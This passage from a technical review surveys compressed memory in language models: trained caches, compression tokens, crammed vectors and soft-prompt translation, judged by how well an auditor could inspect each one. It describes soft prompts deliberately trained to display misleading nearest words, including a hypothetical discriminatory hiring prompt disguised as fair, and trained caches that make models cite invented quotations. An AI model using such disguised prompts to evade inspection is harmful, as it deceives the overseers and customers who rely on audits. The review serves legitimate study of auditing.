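These small losses are net figures. Llama 3.1 8B lost 42 correct answers after the swap and gained 34 others. Some of these changes may be random, but Diaz doesn't report a repeat run with an unaltered cache, which would show how many. With 200 questions, the result for this model is compatible with anything from a gain of 4.5 points to a loss of 12.5. Only the loss on Qwen3 is distinguishable from zero, and only barely.

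The design is a bigger problem than the sample size. Both caches in each pair started from the same Wikipedia article about gradients, so if keys barely change in training, the swap replaced each key with a nearly identical one. The experiment shows that small differences between keys matter little, but not that one document's keys would work for any other document. Diaz also reports no test of the combined cache on questions about the document that supplied the keys, which it should fail if the values carry the content. The caches had received a quarter to a sixth as much training as the best ones in the original work. The finding that values change much more than keys is well supported across several model sizes. "Keys route, values store" is a reasonable hypothesis, but 200 questions and three models are too few to settle it.

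Stable keys could also mislead an inspector. Diaz did not try searching token by token for a text with matching keys, but such a search might find the text the cache started from. In these experiments, that would be the article about gradients, even though the model uses the cache to answer questions about patients.

### Disturbance on unrelated questions

Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues (2026), in *Cartridges++*, a study published in September, measured two requirements for a cache C that replaces a document x:

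R⁺ = average over questions q about x of D( p(· | x, q) ‖ p(· | C, q) )

R⁻ = average over unrelated questions q of D( p(· | q) ‖ p(· | C, q) )

D is a measure, such as the KL divergence, of how much two sets of probabilities differ. A low R⁺ means the model answers questions about the document as it would with the full text, and a low R⁻ means the cache has little effect on its other answers. Self-study trains only for a low R⁺, because all its conversations are about the document.

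The team estimated R⁻ with 1,500 general-knowledge questions and 541 requests containing instructions that can be checked, such as avoiding commas. A separate language model flagged answers that contained an invented quotation from the loaded document or cited the document as their source.

On documents of over 100,000 tokens, Cartridges preserved more of the model's performance on questions about the document than eviction methods did. On unrelated questions, evicted caches left the model close to its normal behaviour, whereas Cartridges changed it more than the full document did.

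For example, the team loaded a cache of patient records and asked when the current Dalai Lama was born. The model answered 1955 instead of 1935 and quoted the records as stating "The Dalai Lama was born in 1955," a sentence they do not contain. When asked for a short biography of a "John Doe", the model wrote that he had pancreatic cancer and underwent a course of chemotherapy. That answer passed the automatic check, which covered only commas, highlighting and the name. When the team loaded a cache of language-processing papers, the model answered a question about superconductors correctly but invented a quotation from the papers to support the answer.

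The model also rarely indicated when a Cartridge lacked the answer. For each of two collections, Laguna and colleagues asked 50 questions about other documents of the same kind. The model responded that it lacked the information in at most 10% of cases with a Cartridge, compared with 36% to 98% with the full document, no document or an evicted cache.

The attention formula suggests how this happens. When a model attends to a cache and a conversation together, each attention head's output is a weighted average:

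output = s · z + (1 − s) · u

z is the head's output if it attended only to the cache, u is its output if it attended only to the conversation, and s is the cache's share of the attention. Laguna and colleagues argue that a model can largely ignore a computed cache when a question is unrelated to it, but that trained caches lose this property. Self-study includes no unrelated questions, which would push s towards zero.

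An inspector can test the text instead of a complete computed cache, but this does not work for a trained cache. An agent might correctly answer a hundred questions about the press list, and the inspector would still not know what the cache will do when someone asks the agent to order toner. The tests have to include unrelated requests, and someone has to read the answers, because a correct answer can still rely on an invented source. The invented quotations also make it doubtful that a document can be recovered by asking the model to repeat it.

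### Data mixing and routing

Laguna and colleagues tested two repairs. Data mixing adds general conversations to the training set and trains the cache so that the model answers them as it would with no cache loaded. The disturbance fell substantially even when these conversations made up only 1% of the training tokens. The team recommends 5%, since large shares reduce accuracy on the document.

A router leaves the cache unchanged and controls whether it is loaded for each question. It turns the question into a vector, finds the ten most similar self-study questions, and loads the cache if their average similarity is above a threshold. In tests, it accepted over 90% of questions about the document and rejected over 90% of unrelated ones. Neither longer training nor an instruction to ignore irrelevant documents reliably solved the problem.

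Routing is a more useful fix than data mixing for predicting the cache's effects. When the router rejects a question, the model behaves exactly as it would without the cache, and an inspector can calculate the router's decision on any question in advance. Data mixing gives no such guarantee, and its benefit may not extend to requests unlike those in the mixture.

### How much of the original cache survives

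Other methods keep more of the computed cache than Cartridges do. Attention Matching, from Zweiger, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching*, keeps some of the original keys and calculates new values for them:

1. It collects the queries that the model produces while repeating the document and responding to a few prompts about it.
2. It keeps the keys that receive the most attention from those queries. A slower version instead adds keys one at a time to reproduce the total attention.
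3. It gives each kept key a bias, so that the key also counts for the deleted keys it replaces.
4. It finds the values C_v that best reproduce the original outputs, by least squares:

C_v = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY

Each row of X holds one query's attention shares over the kept keys, and the matching row of Y holds the full cache's output for that query. The method takes seconds to minutes. At 50-fold compression, it beat Cartridges on questions about documents of 5,000 to 8,000 tokens, but Cartridges did better on the patient records at 100-fold. Laguna and colleagues found that the method changes answers to unrelated questions less than Cartridges does, but more than eviction does. Because the kept keys are unaltered, someone with the model's weights could probably work out which words they came from, but not what the new values add.

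The method in *Still* (O'Neill, Sandomirsky and colleagues, 2026) keeps none of the original cache entries. It uses a small trained network for each layer of the model to turn any computed cache into new keys and values in a single pass, at 8-fold to 200-fold compression. With a 256,000-token context and 100-fold compression, the model answered 40.7% of questions correctly, compared with 55% with the full context and 22% with none. The text determines the new cache, so an auditor can run the model and the networks on the text again and compare the two caches.

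In *Cartridges at Scale*, Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026) train a separate cache for each document, starting from a computed cache. As compression rose from 2-fold to 100-fold, accuracy on patient records fell only from 81.1% to 77.3%, but accuracy on calculations from financial reports fell from 62.7% to 23.0%. Compression seems to damage exact figures in tables most.

| Method | Keys | Values | What an auditor must repeat |
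|---|---|---|---|
| KVzip | some of the originals | some of the originals | a run on the text and the selection |
| Attention Matching | some of the originals | refitted | a run on the text and the fit, with the same queries |
| Still | new | new | a run on the text and one pass of the small networks |
| Cartridges, Cartridges at Scale | trained | trained | the whole training |

Hardalov and colleagues also found that testing caches one at a time can be misleading. With 20 separately trained caches, one per patient, the model scored 73.6% when only the right one was loaded. With all 20 loaded, it scored 26.0%, worse than its 37.5% with no records. Eyuboglu and colleagues had reported that separately trained caches work together, but they had tested only pairs. When Hardalov and colleagues trained the caches together, the score with all 20 loaded rose to 77.8%. On questions about patients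 whose cache was missing, loading the other patients' caches still lowered the score below the 37.5% baseline, to between 27% and 31%.

An auditor checking where a trained cache came from would need the training conversations as well as the document. Laguna and colleagues used 130,872 question-and-answer pairs for patient records of about 114,000 tokens, more than one pair per token. The pairs are plain text, so an operator who saves them has a searchable record of what shaped the cache. Correcting a fact, such as changing the launch day from Thursday to Friday, means writing new conversations and training again. If each document has its own cache, only the corrected document's cache needs retraining, although the operator should then test it alongside the others.

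## Learned compression tokens and what they keep

A trained model produces compression tokens from a text in a single run. These tokens usually keep enough to answer common questions, but they tend to lose details the model would not have guessed. Researchers can get a model to reproduce more than a thousand tokens exactly from a single vector, but that vector makes the model worse at other tasks.

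### From N tokens to K vectors

Ye, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Fix the Structural Bottleneck*, give the general form. A compressor f turns a context of N tokens into K vectors, and the reader model D answers a question q from those vectors instead of the text:

Z = f(x₁, …, x_N)

answer = D(Z, q)

K is much smaller than N, and N/K is the compression ratio. Replacing the 20-token note about Maria with one vector gives a ratio of 20. Gradient descent trains the compressor to reduce the reader model's errors in repeating each text, continuing it or answering questions about it from the vectors alone.

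Mu, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, trained one model both to compress prompts and to use the compressed versions. They put a special gist token between an instruction, such as "Translate French:", and its input, such as "The cat". They then changed the attention mask, which sets which tokens each token may attend to, so that tokens after the gist token could not attend to tokens before it. After that point, the model could get information about the instruction only through the gist token, so ordinary training in following instructions also taught it to compress the instruction into that token. The system saves the keys and values that the model computes at the gist token.

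With LLaMA-7B, one gist token could replace hand-written instructions that averaged 26 tokens. ChatGPT rated the answers against those of a model given the full instruction, on a scale where 50% would mean equal quality. The gist model scored 45.8%, compared with 24.6% for a model given one keyword and 22.2% for a model given no instruction. Short instructions for common tasks are an easy case, so these scores are weak evidence that a vector can hold a page of facts.

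Later designs handled longer texts. AutoCompressors (2023) compress a document one segment at a time and carry the accumulated vectors forward. The in-context autoencoder, or ICAE (2024), leaves the reader model frozen and uses a copy of it with a LoRA adapter as the compressor. It compresses text about 4-fold. 500xCompressor uses the same arrangement but gives the reader keys and values for every layer instead of one vector per compression token. It reaches ratios of up to 480, but *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) reports a substantial loss of quality.

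These ratios are in tokens, not bytes. One input vector for Llama-3.1-8B takes up 8 KiB, about four times the size of 510 tokens of English text. The vector has more than enough capacity to hold the text, so the losses must come from how the compressor and the reader model use it.

Ye and colleagues found two causes. In ICAE, each compression token gathers information independently, and many of them attend to the same passages while other passages get little attention. Detail also fades in the later layers. When they trained simple compressors on the activations of one layer at a time, the worst results came from the last layer, the one most designs take their vectors from. Their own compressor combines activations from all layers and jointly plans how to divide the text among the vectors. It raised the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, by up to 18.5%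 over earlier compressors.

### Answers from one vector per 510 tokens

*FlexComp* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared three compressors at three compression ratios, using Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of questions about texts. The third compressor, SAC, is a 2026 design that drops the training task of repeating the text. The table shows F1 scores out of 100. Each compressor was trained separately for each ratio.

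| Compressor | 34 vectors per 510 tokens (15×) | 10 vectors (51×) | 1 vector (510×) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAE | 44.7 | 41.2 | 36.9 |
| 500xCompressor | 49.1 | 43.1 | 34.6 |
| SAC | 54.9 | 46.3 | 39.1 |

Scores fall surprisingly little as the compression ratio rises from 15 to 510. Zhao and colleagues also trained a single model to work at all three ratios and used it to find the fewest vectors each question needed. Excluding questions that the model answered badly even with 34 vectors, 61% needed only one vector, 18% needed ten, and 21% needed all 34.

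These scores also count answers that the model already knew or could guess without the vectors. One passage stated that a film crew had worked in Morocco, Egypt and Germany. When asked where the film was shot, the model with 34 vectors answered "Hollywood", a word that does not appear in the passage. An inspector who questions the reader model about a compressed text could easily mistake such a guess for stored content, and so could a model trained to describe the vectors in words.

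In about 7% of the questions that the model could answer at some compression ratio, it was right with one vector and completely wrong with 34 vectors. For example, a passage about a television series named the actors who played a husband and wife. Asked who played the husband, the model answered correctly with one vector but named the wife's actor with 34. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger memory keeps misleading surface details, whereas a single vector can hold only the gist. That may be part of the explanation, but two separate encodings of a text would produce different answers to some questions by chance alone.

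### Compressing before the question is known

Rate-distortion theory studies how much error a system must accept when it stores data in limited space. Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, published in July, apply it to every kind of compressed memory in language models. In their account, a good compressor C solves this problem:

minimise the average of ℓ(D(C(T), Q), Y), subject to size of C(T) ≤ B

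T is the text, Q is a later question, Y is the right answer, ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer, and B is the budget in bits. They derive a lower limit on the error rate:

P(error) ≥ (H(Y | Q) − B − 1) / log₂ M

H(Y | Q) is the number of bits needed to specify the answer once the question is known, and M is the number of possible answers. If 1,024 answers are equally likely, specifying the answer takes 10 bits, so a 4-bit memory must fail at least half the time.

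This limit doesn't matter in real systems for a single short answer, because one input vector for Llama-3.1-8B has 65,536 bits. The difficulty comes from not knowing which question a user will ask. Suppose a text lists 1,000 appointments, each in one of 1,024 equally likely time slots, and the user will later ask about one of them. A compressor that receives the question with the text needs to keep only 10 bits, but one that runs before the question is asked needs 10,000 bits to guarantee a correct answer. With a budget of 1,000 bits, the second compressor could keep 100 appointments exactly, and the reader model would have to guess the other 900.

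Colaco and Lahjouji calculate that not knowing the question uses up H(Q) bits, the number needed to specify the question. In this example, that is only about 10 bits, which would leave 990 of the 1,000 for the answer. The memory actually holds an average of one bit per appointment, so their formula greatly understates the loss, though their qualitative conclusion still holds.

The vectors take up the same space whatever information they have lost, and nothing marks the loss for the reader model. Like a trimmed cache, they could keep the launch date but lose the ban on emailing the press list.

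Colaco and Lahjouji recommend memory that can restore what it dropped. Zhao and colleagues tested one way to do this, with a system that first answers from one vector per chunk and, if the reader model's confidence is low, compresses the text again into more vectors. The system kept over 98% of the accuracy achieved with 15-fold compression, at average compression ratios of up to 266. It works only if the operator has kept the original text, and the model's confidence is an imperfect guide to answer quality (rank correlation of about 0.57). Colaco and Lahjouji's experiments used trimmed caches and text summaries, so they did not test learned vectors directly.

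### Which details disappear first

The surprise of a token is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave it beforehand. A token with probability 1/2 carries 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 carries 10 bits. Several results suggest that high-surprise details are the hardest to keep.

Colaco and Lahjouji cite a study in which models answered questions about long documents almost as well from gist tokens as from the full text. But the models failed at exact recall, in ways described as "lost by the boundary", "lost if surprise" and "lost along the way". On long inputs, averaging groups of vectors often worked about as well as trained gist tokens.

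In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) added a text to a vector one token at a time and counted the training steps each new token needed. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rank correlation between a token's surprise and its number of steps was 0.59, and it was positive in all 50 passages. In *Large Language Model as Token Compressor and Decompressor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a compressor that adjusts how much space each passage gets. It gave more space to surprising passages, with a rank correlation of 0.57 on Wikipedia, and to passages dense in names and rare words.

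In the agent's note, "Maria" is therefore probably harder to keep than "approves", because a model can guess that press texts need approval but not who gives it. None of these experiments compares names, numbers and negations directly, so the order in which a compressor loses them is still unknown. The training also doesn't give a detail extra protection when an action depends on it, unless the training questions happen to cover that detail.

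### Cramming a text into one vector

Kuratov and colleagues asked how much a vector could hold if no compressor stood in the way. They put one trainable vector e in front of a text and used gradient descent to find the numbers that best made a frozen model predict that text:

L(e) = −Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | e, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

This is the same procedure as tuning a soft prompt, with a single text as the task. The researchers repeated it for 50 texts at each length and recorded the longest length at which the model predicted at least 99% of tokens correctly. The last column shows by how many bits the vector reduced the model's surprisal on book passages.

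| Model | Book passages | Random words | Surprise removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 tokens | 316 tokens | 2,120 bits |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 tokens | 460 tokens | 3,292 bits |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 tokens | 792 tokens | 4,866 bits |

Fan fiction published after October 2024 gave the same maximum lengths as the books, so the models had not simply memorised the books. One vector could also hold hundreds of tokens of random words, so the result does not depend entirely on the predictability of English. For Llama-3.1-8B, the vector removed 4,500 to 4,900 bits of surprise for books, fan fiction and random words alike. The limit therefore seems to depend on the amount of surprise in a text rather than its length. This limit is about 7% of the bits in the vector, and would cover just under half of the thousand appointments.

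With Llama-3.2-1B, 16 vectors held 7,168 tokens, or 448 tokens each. Ordinary compressors achieve only about 10-fold compression without loss, so vectors can hold far more than these compressors put into them.

### Why 99% accuracy can mean no text at all

Kuratov and colleagues measured accuracy under teacher forcing, where the model receives the correct preceding tokens at each position, even if it has just predicted a wrong one. In free generation, the model continues from its own output, so an early mistake can make the rest of the text wrong.

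Tarasov and colleagues repeated the procedure with Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy was 99.1% under teacher forcing and 0.4% in free generation. Under teacher forcing, almost all the mistakes were at the start, and the model got the first two tokens wrong every time. These two tokens contribute little to a loss summed over a thousand or more, which may be why training did not correct them. An inspector who loaded such a vector and let the model generate freely would recover almost none of the text, but supplying the first two tokens would probably recover much of it.

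Other runs in the same paper gave free-generation scores of 1.3% and 40%. The 40% average had a standard deviation of 49 points, so most texts came out either nearly perfect or almost entirely wrong.

Progressive cramming removes the problem by demanding exactness from the beginning:

1. Train the vector until the model predicts the first token of the text correctly.
2. Add the next token to the target and continue training from the current vector until every token is right.
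3. Repeat until the vector can no longer reach perfect accuracy within a fixed number of training steps.

Under teacher forcing, the model predicts each token from the correct preceding text. If it gets every token right, it will also copy the passage exactly when it runs on its own output, because that output matches the correct text at every step. This holds as long as the model always picks its most probable token. With Llama-3.1-8B, Tarasov and colleagues reached an average of 1,438 tokens over 50 passages (standard deviation 380). An earlier setting averaged 1,064 over ten passages. The longest runs took about a day on one A100 GPU.

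### Exact reproduction without understanding

Tarasov and colleagues then tested whether a crammed vector helps the model use the text. For each question in HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation, they crammed the opening text into a vector and placed it before the original text. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 61.9% to 40.8%, even though it still had the full text. Guessing gives 25%. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, accuracy fell from 63.5% to 43.3%. These figures cover only the vectors that reproduced their text perfectly.

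On MMLU, where the model had to write its answer, accuracy dropped to almost zero and the output contained no valid answers. A random vector in the same position did little harm, so the damage came from the vector's learned values.

The team traced the damage by blocking attention to the vector at selected layers. Blocking it at the first several layers together restored HellaSwag accuracy to normal but destroyed the model's ability to reproduce the text, so the same early computations carry the text and disrupt the model's other work. Blocking it at any one of the late layers changed almost nothing, even though the vector received the most attention there. The pattern was the same in Pythia-1.4B and SmolLM2-1.7B.

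Much of this is due to training, which optimized the vector only to make the model recite one sequence, never to help it answer a question. The single vectors in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, support many answers about a text but were not trained to reproduce all of it. Exact reproduction therefore doesn't prove that the model can use the content. A system could have the model write out the text first and answer from that, but a text file would then be a better way to store it, since the vector takes up 8 KiB and 1,438 tokens of English take up less than 6 KiB.

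The numbers also lack a stable meaning that an inspector could learn. Tarasov and colleagues started from one vector and compressed the same text into it at different learning rates, which set the size of each training step. For Llama-3.1-8B, the resulting vectors reproduced the text equally well. But they were about 1.5 times as far from each other as from the starting point, and had moved in largely unrelated directions.

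In another test, the team looked for a code shared across texts. They trained 256 common directions on 50 texts with SmolLM2-1.7B, so that each text needed only its own mixture of them. This worked for an average of 742 tokens, but the average fell to 9 when they kept the directions fixed and tried 50 new texts. Working out what the directions meant for the first 50 texts would therefore reveal almost nothing about a new one.

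A crammed vector therefore passes the text recovery test perfectly but is still hard to inspect in other ways. An auditor can confirm that it reproduces the note about Maria, but many different vectors reproduce that note, and they may affect the agent's other behaviour differently. Correcting a crammed vector requires training again, as with a trained cache.

### Learned codes that look like tokens

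Li and colleagues' compressor, published in March 2026, writes discrete codes instead of continuous vectors. They added about 8,000 new entries to a language model's vocabulary and trained the model to translate text into these codes and back. The compressor writes codes one at a time and decides when to stop. A penalty keeps the number of codes K close to a target ratio r for a text of N tokens:

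L_len = (K/N − 1/r)²

At a ratio of 4, the agent's note becomes about five codes. At two bytes each, they take 10 bytes, a tenth of the size of the text. The codes are also easier to handle than vectors, because an inspector can list them, count them and search for repeats.

However, a code's meaning is not apparent from the code itself. Li and colleagues found that two sentences about governments reforming the economy shared some codes despite using different words, which suggests that codes can stand for general ideas. But the same code can produce different words in different contexts, and the same sentence can be encoded as several different sequences. Passages that shared a code had an average similarity of 0.75 according to a separate encoder, but this figure is hard to interpret without the same measurement for randomly paired passages.

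A dictionary of the codes would therefore give topics at best. An editor could replace the code that seems to stand for "Thursday", but the reader model interprets each code in the context of the others, so the meaning of the rest of the note might change too. Li and colleagues also trained a model to take a question in codes and write its answer in codes, with no ordinary text in between.

The gap between teacher forcing and free generation also appears here. At 4-fold compression, Li and colleagues report teacher-forced BLEU scores of 99 for their codes and 98 for ICAE on Wikipedia reconstruction. When the models had to continue from their own output, the scores were 58 and 29 for 100-token texts, and 38 and 9 for 500-token texts. Li and colleagues had trained their model partly on its own predictions to reduce this problem, which probably accounts for some of its lead. An inspector should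 therefore check how a compressor's reconstruction score was measured before relying on the compressor to recover a stored text.

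## Translating soft prompts and compression tokens into words

Soft prompts and compression tokens enter a language model in the same place as the vectors of ordinary words, so one can try to read them by looking up the nearest word to each. This usually produces gibberish, and a developer can train a soft prompt so that its nearest words spell out almost any text. Newer methods get the model to describe the vectors, or train a second model to translate them. The resulting text often names the right task, but the best translations kept only about a third of the soft prompt's performance when researchers used them as prompts.

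### Replacing each vector with its nearest word

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, introduced soft prompts of this kind as a cheap alternative to retraining a model. They tuned the vectors P to make the right answer Y to each input X as likely as possible, with the model's weights θ fixed:

P* = argmax over P of Σ log p(Y | P, X; θ)

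A prompt of five vectors for the largest model tested, which has 11 billion weights, contains only 20,480 numbers. With a prompt of 100 vectors, that model did as well on a set of language tests as it did after full retraining.

To read a prompt vector p, they compared it with the vector e_w that the model stores for each word w, and took the closest match:

word(p) = argmax over w of cos(p, e_w)

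The five words closest to each soft prompt vector often had nearly the same meaning, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", which did not happen with random vectors. The labels the model was supposed to output also appeared among the neighbours. Prompts for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions of which roughly a fifth are about nature or science, had many neighbours like "science" and "technology". The words did not form an instruction when read in order.

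Other prompts are even harder to interpret. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable*, a 2026 project page, gives the closest matches for a prompt that makes a model's answers concise as "London" and Bengali, Chinese and Korean words meaning "of individuals", "to intimidate" and "became". None was really close, with cosine similarities of about 0.09. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, report that a model given the nearest words instead of the tuned vectors loses all the gains from tuning.

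### Prompt waywardness

Gibberish at least warns an inspector that the method has failed. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that a soft prompt can also have readable nearest words that are unrelated to what it does. Their hypothesis covers any model, any task with data D and any prompt length L. It holds that there is a small number Δ such that, for every text t of L tokens, some prompt p̃ meets both of these conditions:

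|ℓ(p̃; D) − ℓ(p*; D)| < Δ

nearest words of p̃ = t

Here ℓ is the average loss on test examples, and p* is the best prompt of the same length. The model therefore does the task almost as well with p̃ as with p*, even if t describes a different task or contradicts this one. For example, the words nearest to a prompt for classifying reviews as positive or negative could be an instruction to reverse the sentiment.

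Khashabi and colleagues built such prompts as follows:

1. They chose a task, such as sorting news articles by topic, and an unrelated text t.
2. They set the prompt's starting values to the word vectors of t, written E(t).
3. They trained the prompt on the task, with a penalty for moving away from those word vectors:

ℓ′(p) = ℓ(p; D) + γ ‖p − E(t)‖² / L

4. They looked up the nearest words of the trained prompt and compared them with t.

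The setting γ controls the penalty's strength, and 0.01 worked well for every task. The team used GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million weights, and 62 texts, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences. The table shows averages over all the texts. The loss is relative to the unrestricted accuracy, and the last column measures word overlap with t, where 100 is a perfect match.

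| Dataset | Task | Unrestricted accuracy | Accuracy with imposed text | Loss | Match with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | film reviews, positive or negative | 92.4% | 91.9% | 0.6% | 98.1 |
| SST-5 | film reviews, five ratings | 50.3% | 49.3% | 2.0% | 94.2 |
| AGNews | topic of a news article | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.8% | 97.4 |
| Subj | subjective or objective text | 90.5% | 89.2% | 1.5% | 95.9 |
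| TREC | type of answer a question needs | 88.0% | 86.0% | 2.3% | 86.1 |

One soft prompt sorted news articles with 89.2% accuracy, although its nearest words were an instruction to combine two facts and write down the conclusion. Another rated film reviews, and its nearest words were a line of computer code. When a prompt's nearest words didn't fully match the intended text, the wrong word was sometimes a clue to the real task. For example, "terrible", one of the five ratings in SST-5, appeared in the middle of the code. An inspector can't rely on such clues, because other prompts matched their intended text exactly.

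The problem was worse in larger models, where disguising a prompt reduced accuracy less. On SST-2, the loss in accuracy was 1.2% for a model with 124 million weights and 0.2% for one with 1.5 billion. Very short prompts were harder to disguise. With four vectors, the score for matching the text stayed below 60, but with 14 or more the match was almost perfect and accuracy barely fell.

Khashabi and colleagues also imposed correct descriptions of each task, with an average loss of 1.6%, about the same as the 1.4% for irrelevant texts. Because nearest words that describe the right task are no harder to impose than irrelevant ones, an inspector should not treat them as confirmation.

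These experiments show that people can deliberately train misleading prompts, but they don't show that ordinary training produces them. Such prompts matter most when the inspector has reason to distrust the supplier. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company that sells a soft prompt for ranking job applicants. The words nearest to the prompt describe a fair ranking, but the prompt discriminates against a minority group that the customer's tests leave out.

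### Why the nearest word is a poor guide

One cause is that each word is the nearest one to infinitely many vectors. In an invented example with two-number vectors, "press" is (1.0, 0.0), "toner" is (0.0, 1.0), and the agent sends email only if the second number is above zero. The vectors (0.9, 0.2) and (0.9, −0.2) are equally close to "press", so both translate as "press", but only the first lets the agent send email. In a real model, dozens of layers can turn a small difference at the input into a large difference in behaviour. Conversely, training from different random starting values produces different vectors that do the same job.

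Tuned vectors also tend to lie far from any word. Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues found in *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature* (2023) that soft prompts occupy different regions of the input space from natural language. Patel and colleagues point out that words are scattered thinly through this space and that training never covers the gaps between them. Tuning can exploit those gaps. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) reports that such vectors can give a model substantially more information than the best word sequence of the same length. A translation of equal length will therefore probably lose some information, though a longer text might make up for it.

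Distance cannot be the whole explanation, because Khashabi and colleagues' misleading prompts had to stay close to the words they imitated. Even when a prompt is tuned to lie near real words, those words may not describe it accurately.

The vectors in a prompt also act together. Gradient descent adjusts them all to reduce one shared loss, without requiring each one to have its own meaning. Lester and colleagues found that several vectors in a long prompt often had the same nearest words, and suggested that the prompt may have spare capacity or lack an ordered structure. A method that translates one vector at a time misses any effect that depends on their combination.

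A soft prompt is trained on a set of examples, such as press emails with the right response to each, so there is no original text to check a translation against. A compression token is made from a specific text, such as the note about Maria. If the operator kept the note, an auditor can compare a translation with it, or run the compressor on it again and compare the result with the stored vector. If the note is gone, the auditor can still compress a proposed translation and see how close the result is to the stored vector, much as Vec2Text does with embeddings. This comparison would not work for a crammed vector, because training can produce many different vectors for the same text.

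Researchers developed the methods in the rest of this section for soft prompts and did not test them on compression tokens.

### Letting the model describe its own prompt

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, use a model's ability to write text to put its own internal vectors into words. Their method copies an activation from one run into another, like the patching experiments on search encoders, but the second run asks for a description:

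1. Run the model on the source text and save a hidden state from one layer.
2. If a different model will do the describing, convert the state to that model's format.
3. Run the describing model on a second prompt that contains a placeholder, such as "Tell me facts about X".
4. At a chosen layer, replace the placeholder's hidden state with the saved one and let the model continue writing.

For the last word of "Alexander the Great", states from successive layers produced descriptions of Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander. The second run never receives the source text, so any information about that text in its output must come through the saved state. However, the remaining layers can add facts from training that the state did not contain, such as Alexander's birthplace once the state has identified him.

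In *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2025) applied this to whole soft prompts and called their version InSPEcT. Their second prompt lists a few unrelated tasks, such as "Identify the emotion expressed in this text: joy, sadness, anger, fear", followed by a row of x's, one for each vector in the soft prompt. They replace the hidden states of all the x's together, and the model continues the list by describing one more task.

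The best descriptions named every label and scored 80 to 90 out of 100 for word overlap with a reference description. One for SST-2 read "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". Descriptions were generally more accurate for longer prompts and for prompts that performed better on their task.

InSPEcT can also help predict a prompt's mistakes. Ramati and colleagues trained ten prompts on SNLI, a dataset for classifying whether one sentence follows from another. SNLI has a known flaw: the label can often be predicted from single words. When they asked which features the prompt used, some of those words appeared in the answers. When a word appeared, the model also tended to overuse the label associated with it, and the link was far too strong to be chance.

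A description's omissions are less informative than what it includes. Some descriptions of SST-5 prompts listed only "good", "bad" and "neutral". With those prompts, the model still rated 43.1% of the reviews that deserved "terrible" as "terrible", and rated 50.1% of them "bad". Someone who relied on the descriptions would have expected the model never to use "terrible".

The results also depend heavily on which layers the researcher copies from and to. In a test with an empty second prompt, copying an SST-2 prompt from layer 22 to layer 8 produced text about an enthusiastic film review, while copying from layer 9 to layer 12 produced a remark about the benefits of social media. A 32-layer model has 1,024 possible layer pairs. According to Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, most of them produce nonsense, and testing them all takes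 about 25 minutes per task on an A100 processor.

Choosing the pair is a bigger problem than the computing time. Researchers who already know the task can pick the best one, but an inspector with an unknown prompt may get several fluent descriptions and have no answer to compare them with.

### A trained translator

Kongsomjit and colleagues trained a model specifically to translate soft prompts:

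1. They generated 5,500 small datasets, each with 500 sentences and five related labels, such as music, films, books, art and software.
2. For each dataset, they tuned a soft prompt of 20 vectors that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct assign the right labels.
3. They trained a copy of the same model, using a LoRA adapter, to take the 20 vectors as input and write the five labels.
4. They tested this translator on prompts for datasets that they had kept out of its training.

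The translator named 80% of the correct labels on average (a recall of 0.80). Its average F1 score, which also penalises wrong labels, was 0.68. For a prompt that sorted sentences about drums, pianos, violins, flutes and guitars, the translator named all five instruments but added the harp, cello and banjo, giving a recall of 1.0 and an F1 of about 0.77. InSPEcT scored zero on both measures, even with the best pair of layers from the training data.

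Some of this success may be guesswork. A translator that detected only the topic "musical instruments" could output piano, violin and guitar without detecting each one in the vectors. The researchers chose closely related labels because a translator trained on unrelated ones did worse on new tasks.

A second translator was trained on 539 varied language tasks to write full instructions. One test task was to judge whether one sentence could be the result of another. The translator gave the right labels, "plausible" and "not plausible", but described the task as judging explanations for plot holes. For SST-5, which was unlike its training tasks, it described the prompt as sorting messages into "INVITATION", "RETWEET" and "INFO", which is completely wrong but reads as well as a correct translation.

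### Using the translation as a prompt

Because a fluent translation can be false, Kongsomjit and colleagues also replaced the soft prompt with its translation and had the model do the task. On 96 new tasks, the model's answers scored an average of 22 on ROUGE-L, compared with about 70 with the soft prompts. The translations kept about 32% of the soft prompts' performance, and InSPEcT's descriptions kept 13%. About 84% of the translations did at least as well as a generic prompt with no information about the task, compared with 47% of InSPEcT's descriptions.

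This is a better test than plausibility because it measures whether the words contain information the model needs for the task. The false description of SST-5 would fail it, however convincing it looked. Ramati and colleagues had tried the same test on three of their accurate-sounding descriptions, with mixed results.

| Task | Accuracy with soft prompt | Accuracy with description | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
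| AGNews | 95% | 8.4% | 25% |
| SST-2 | 90% | 75% | 50% |
| Subj | 96% | 62% | 50% |

The AGNews description was a list of the right topics with "Entertainment" added. It scored below chance, probably because a bare list doesn't include an instruction to answer with one of its items. A low score can therefore mean that the text is a poor instruction, even if it describes the task correctly.

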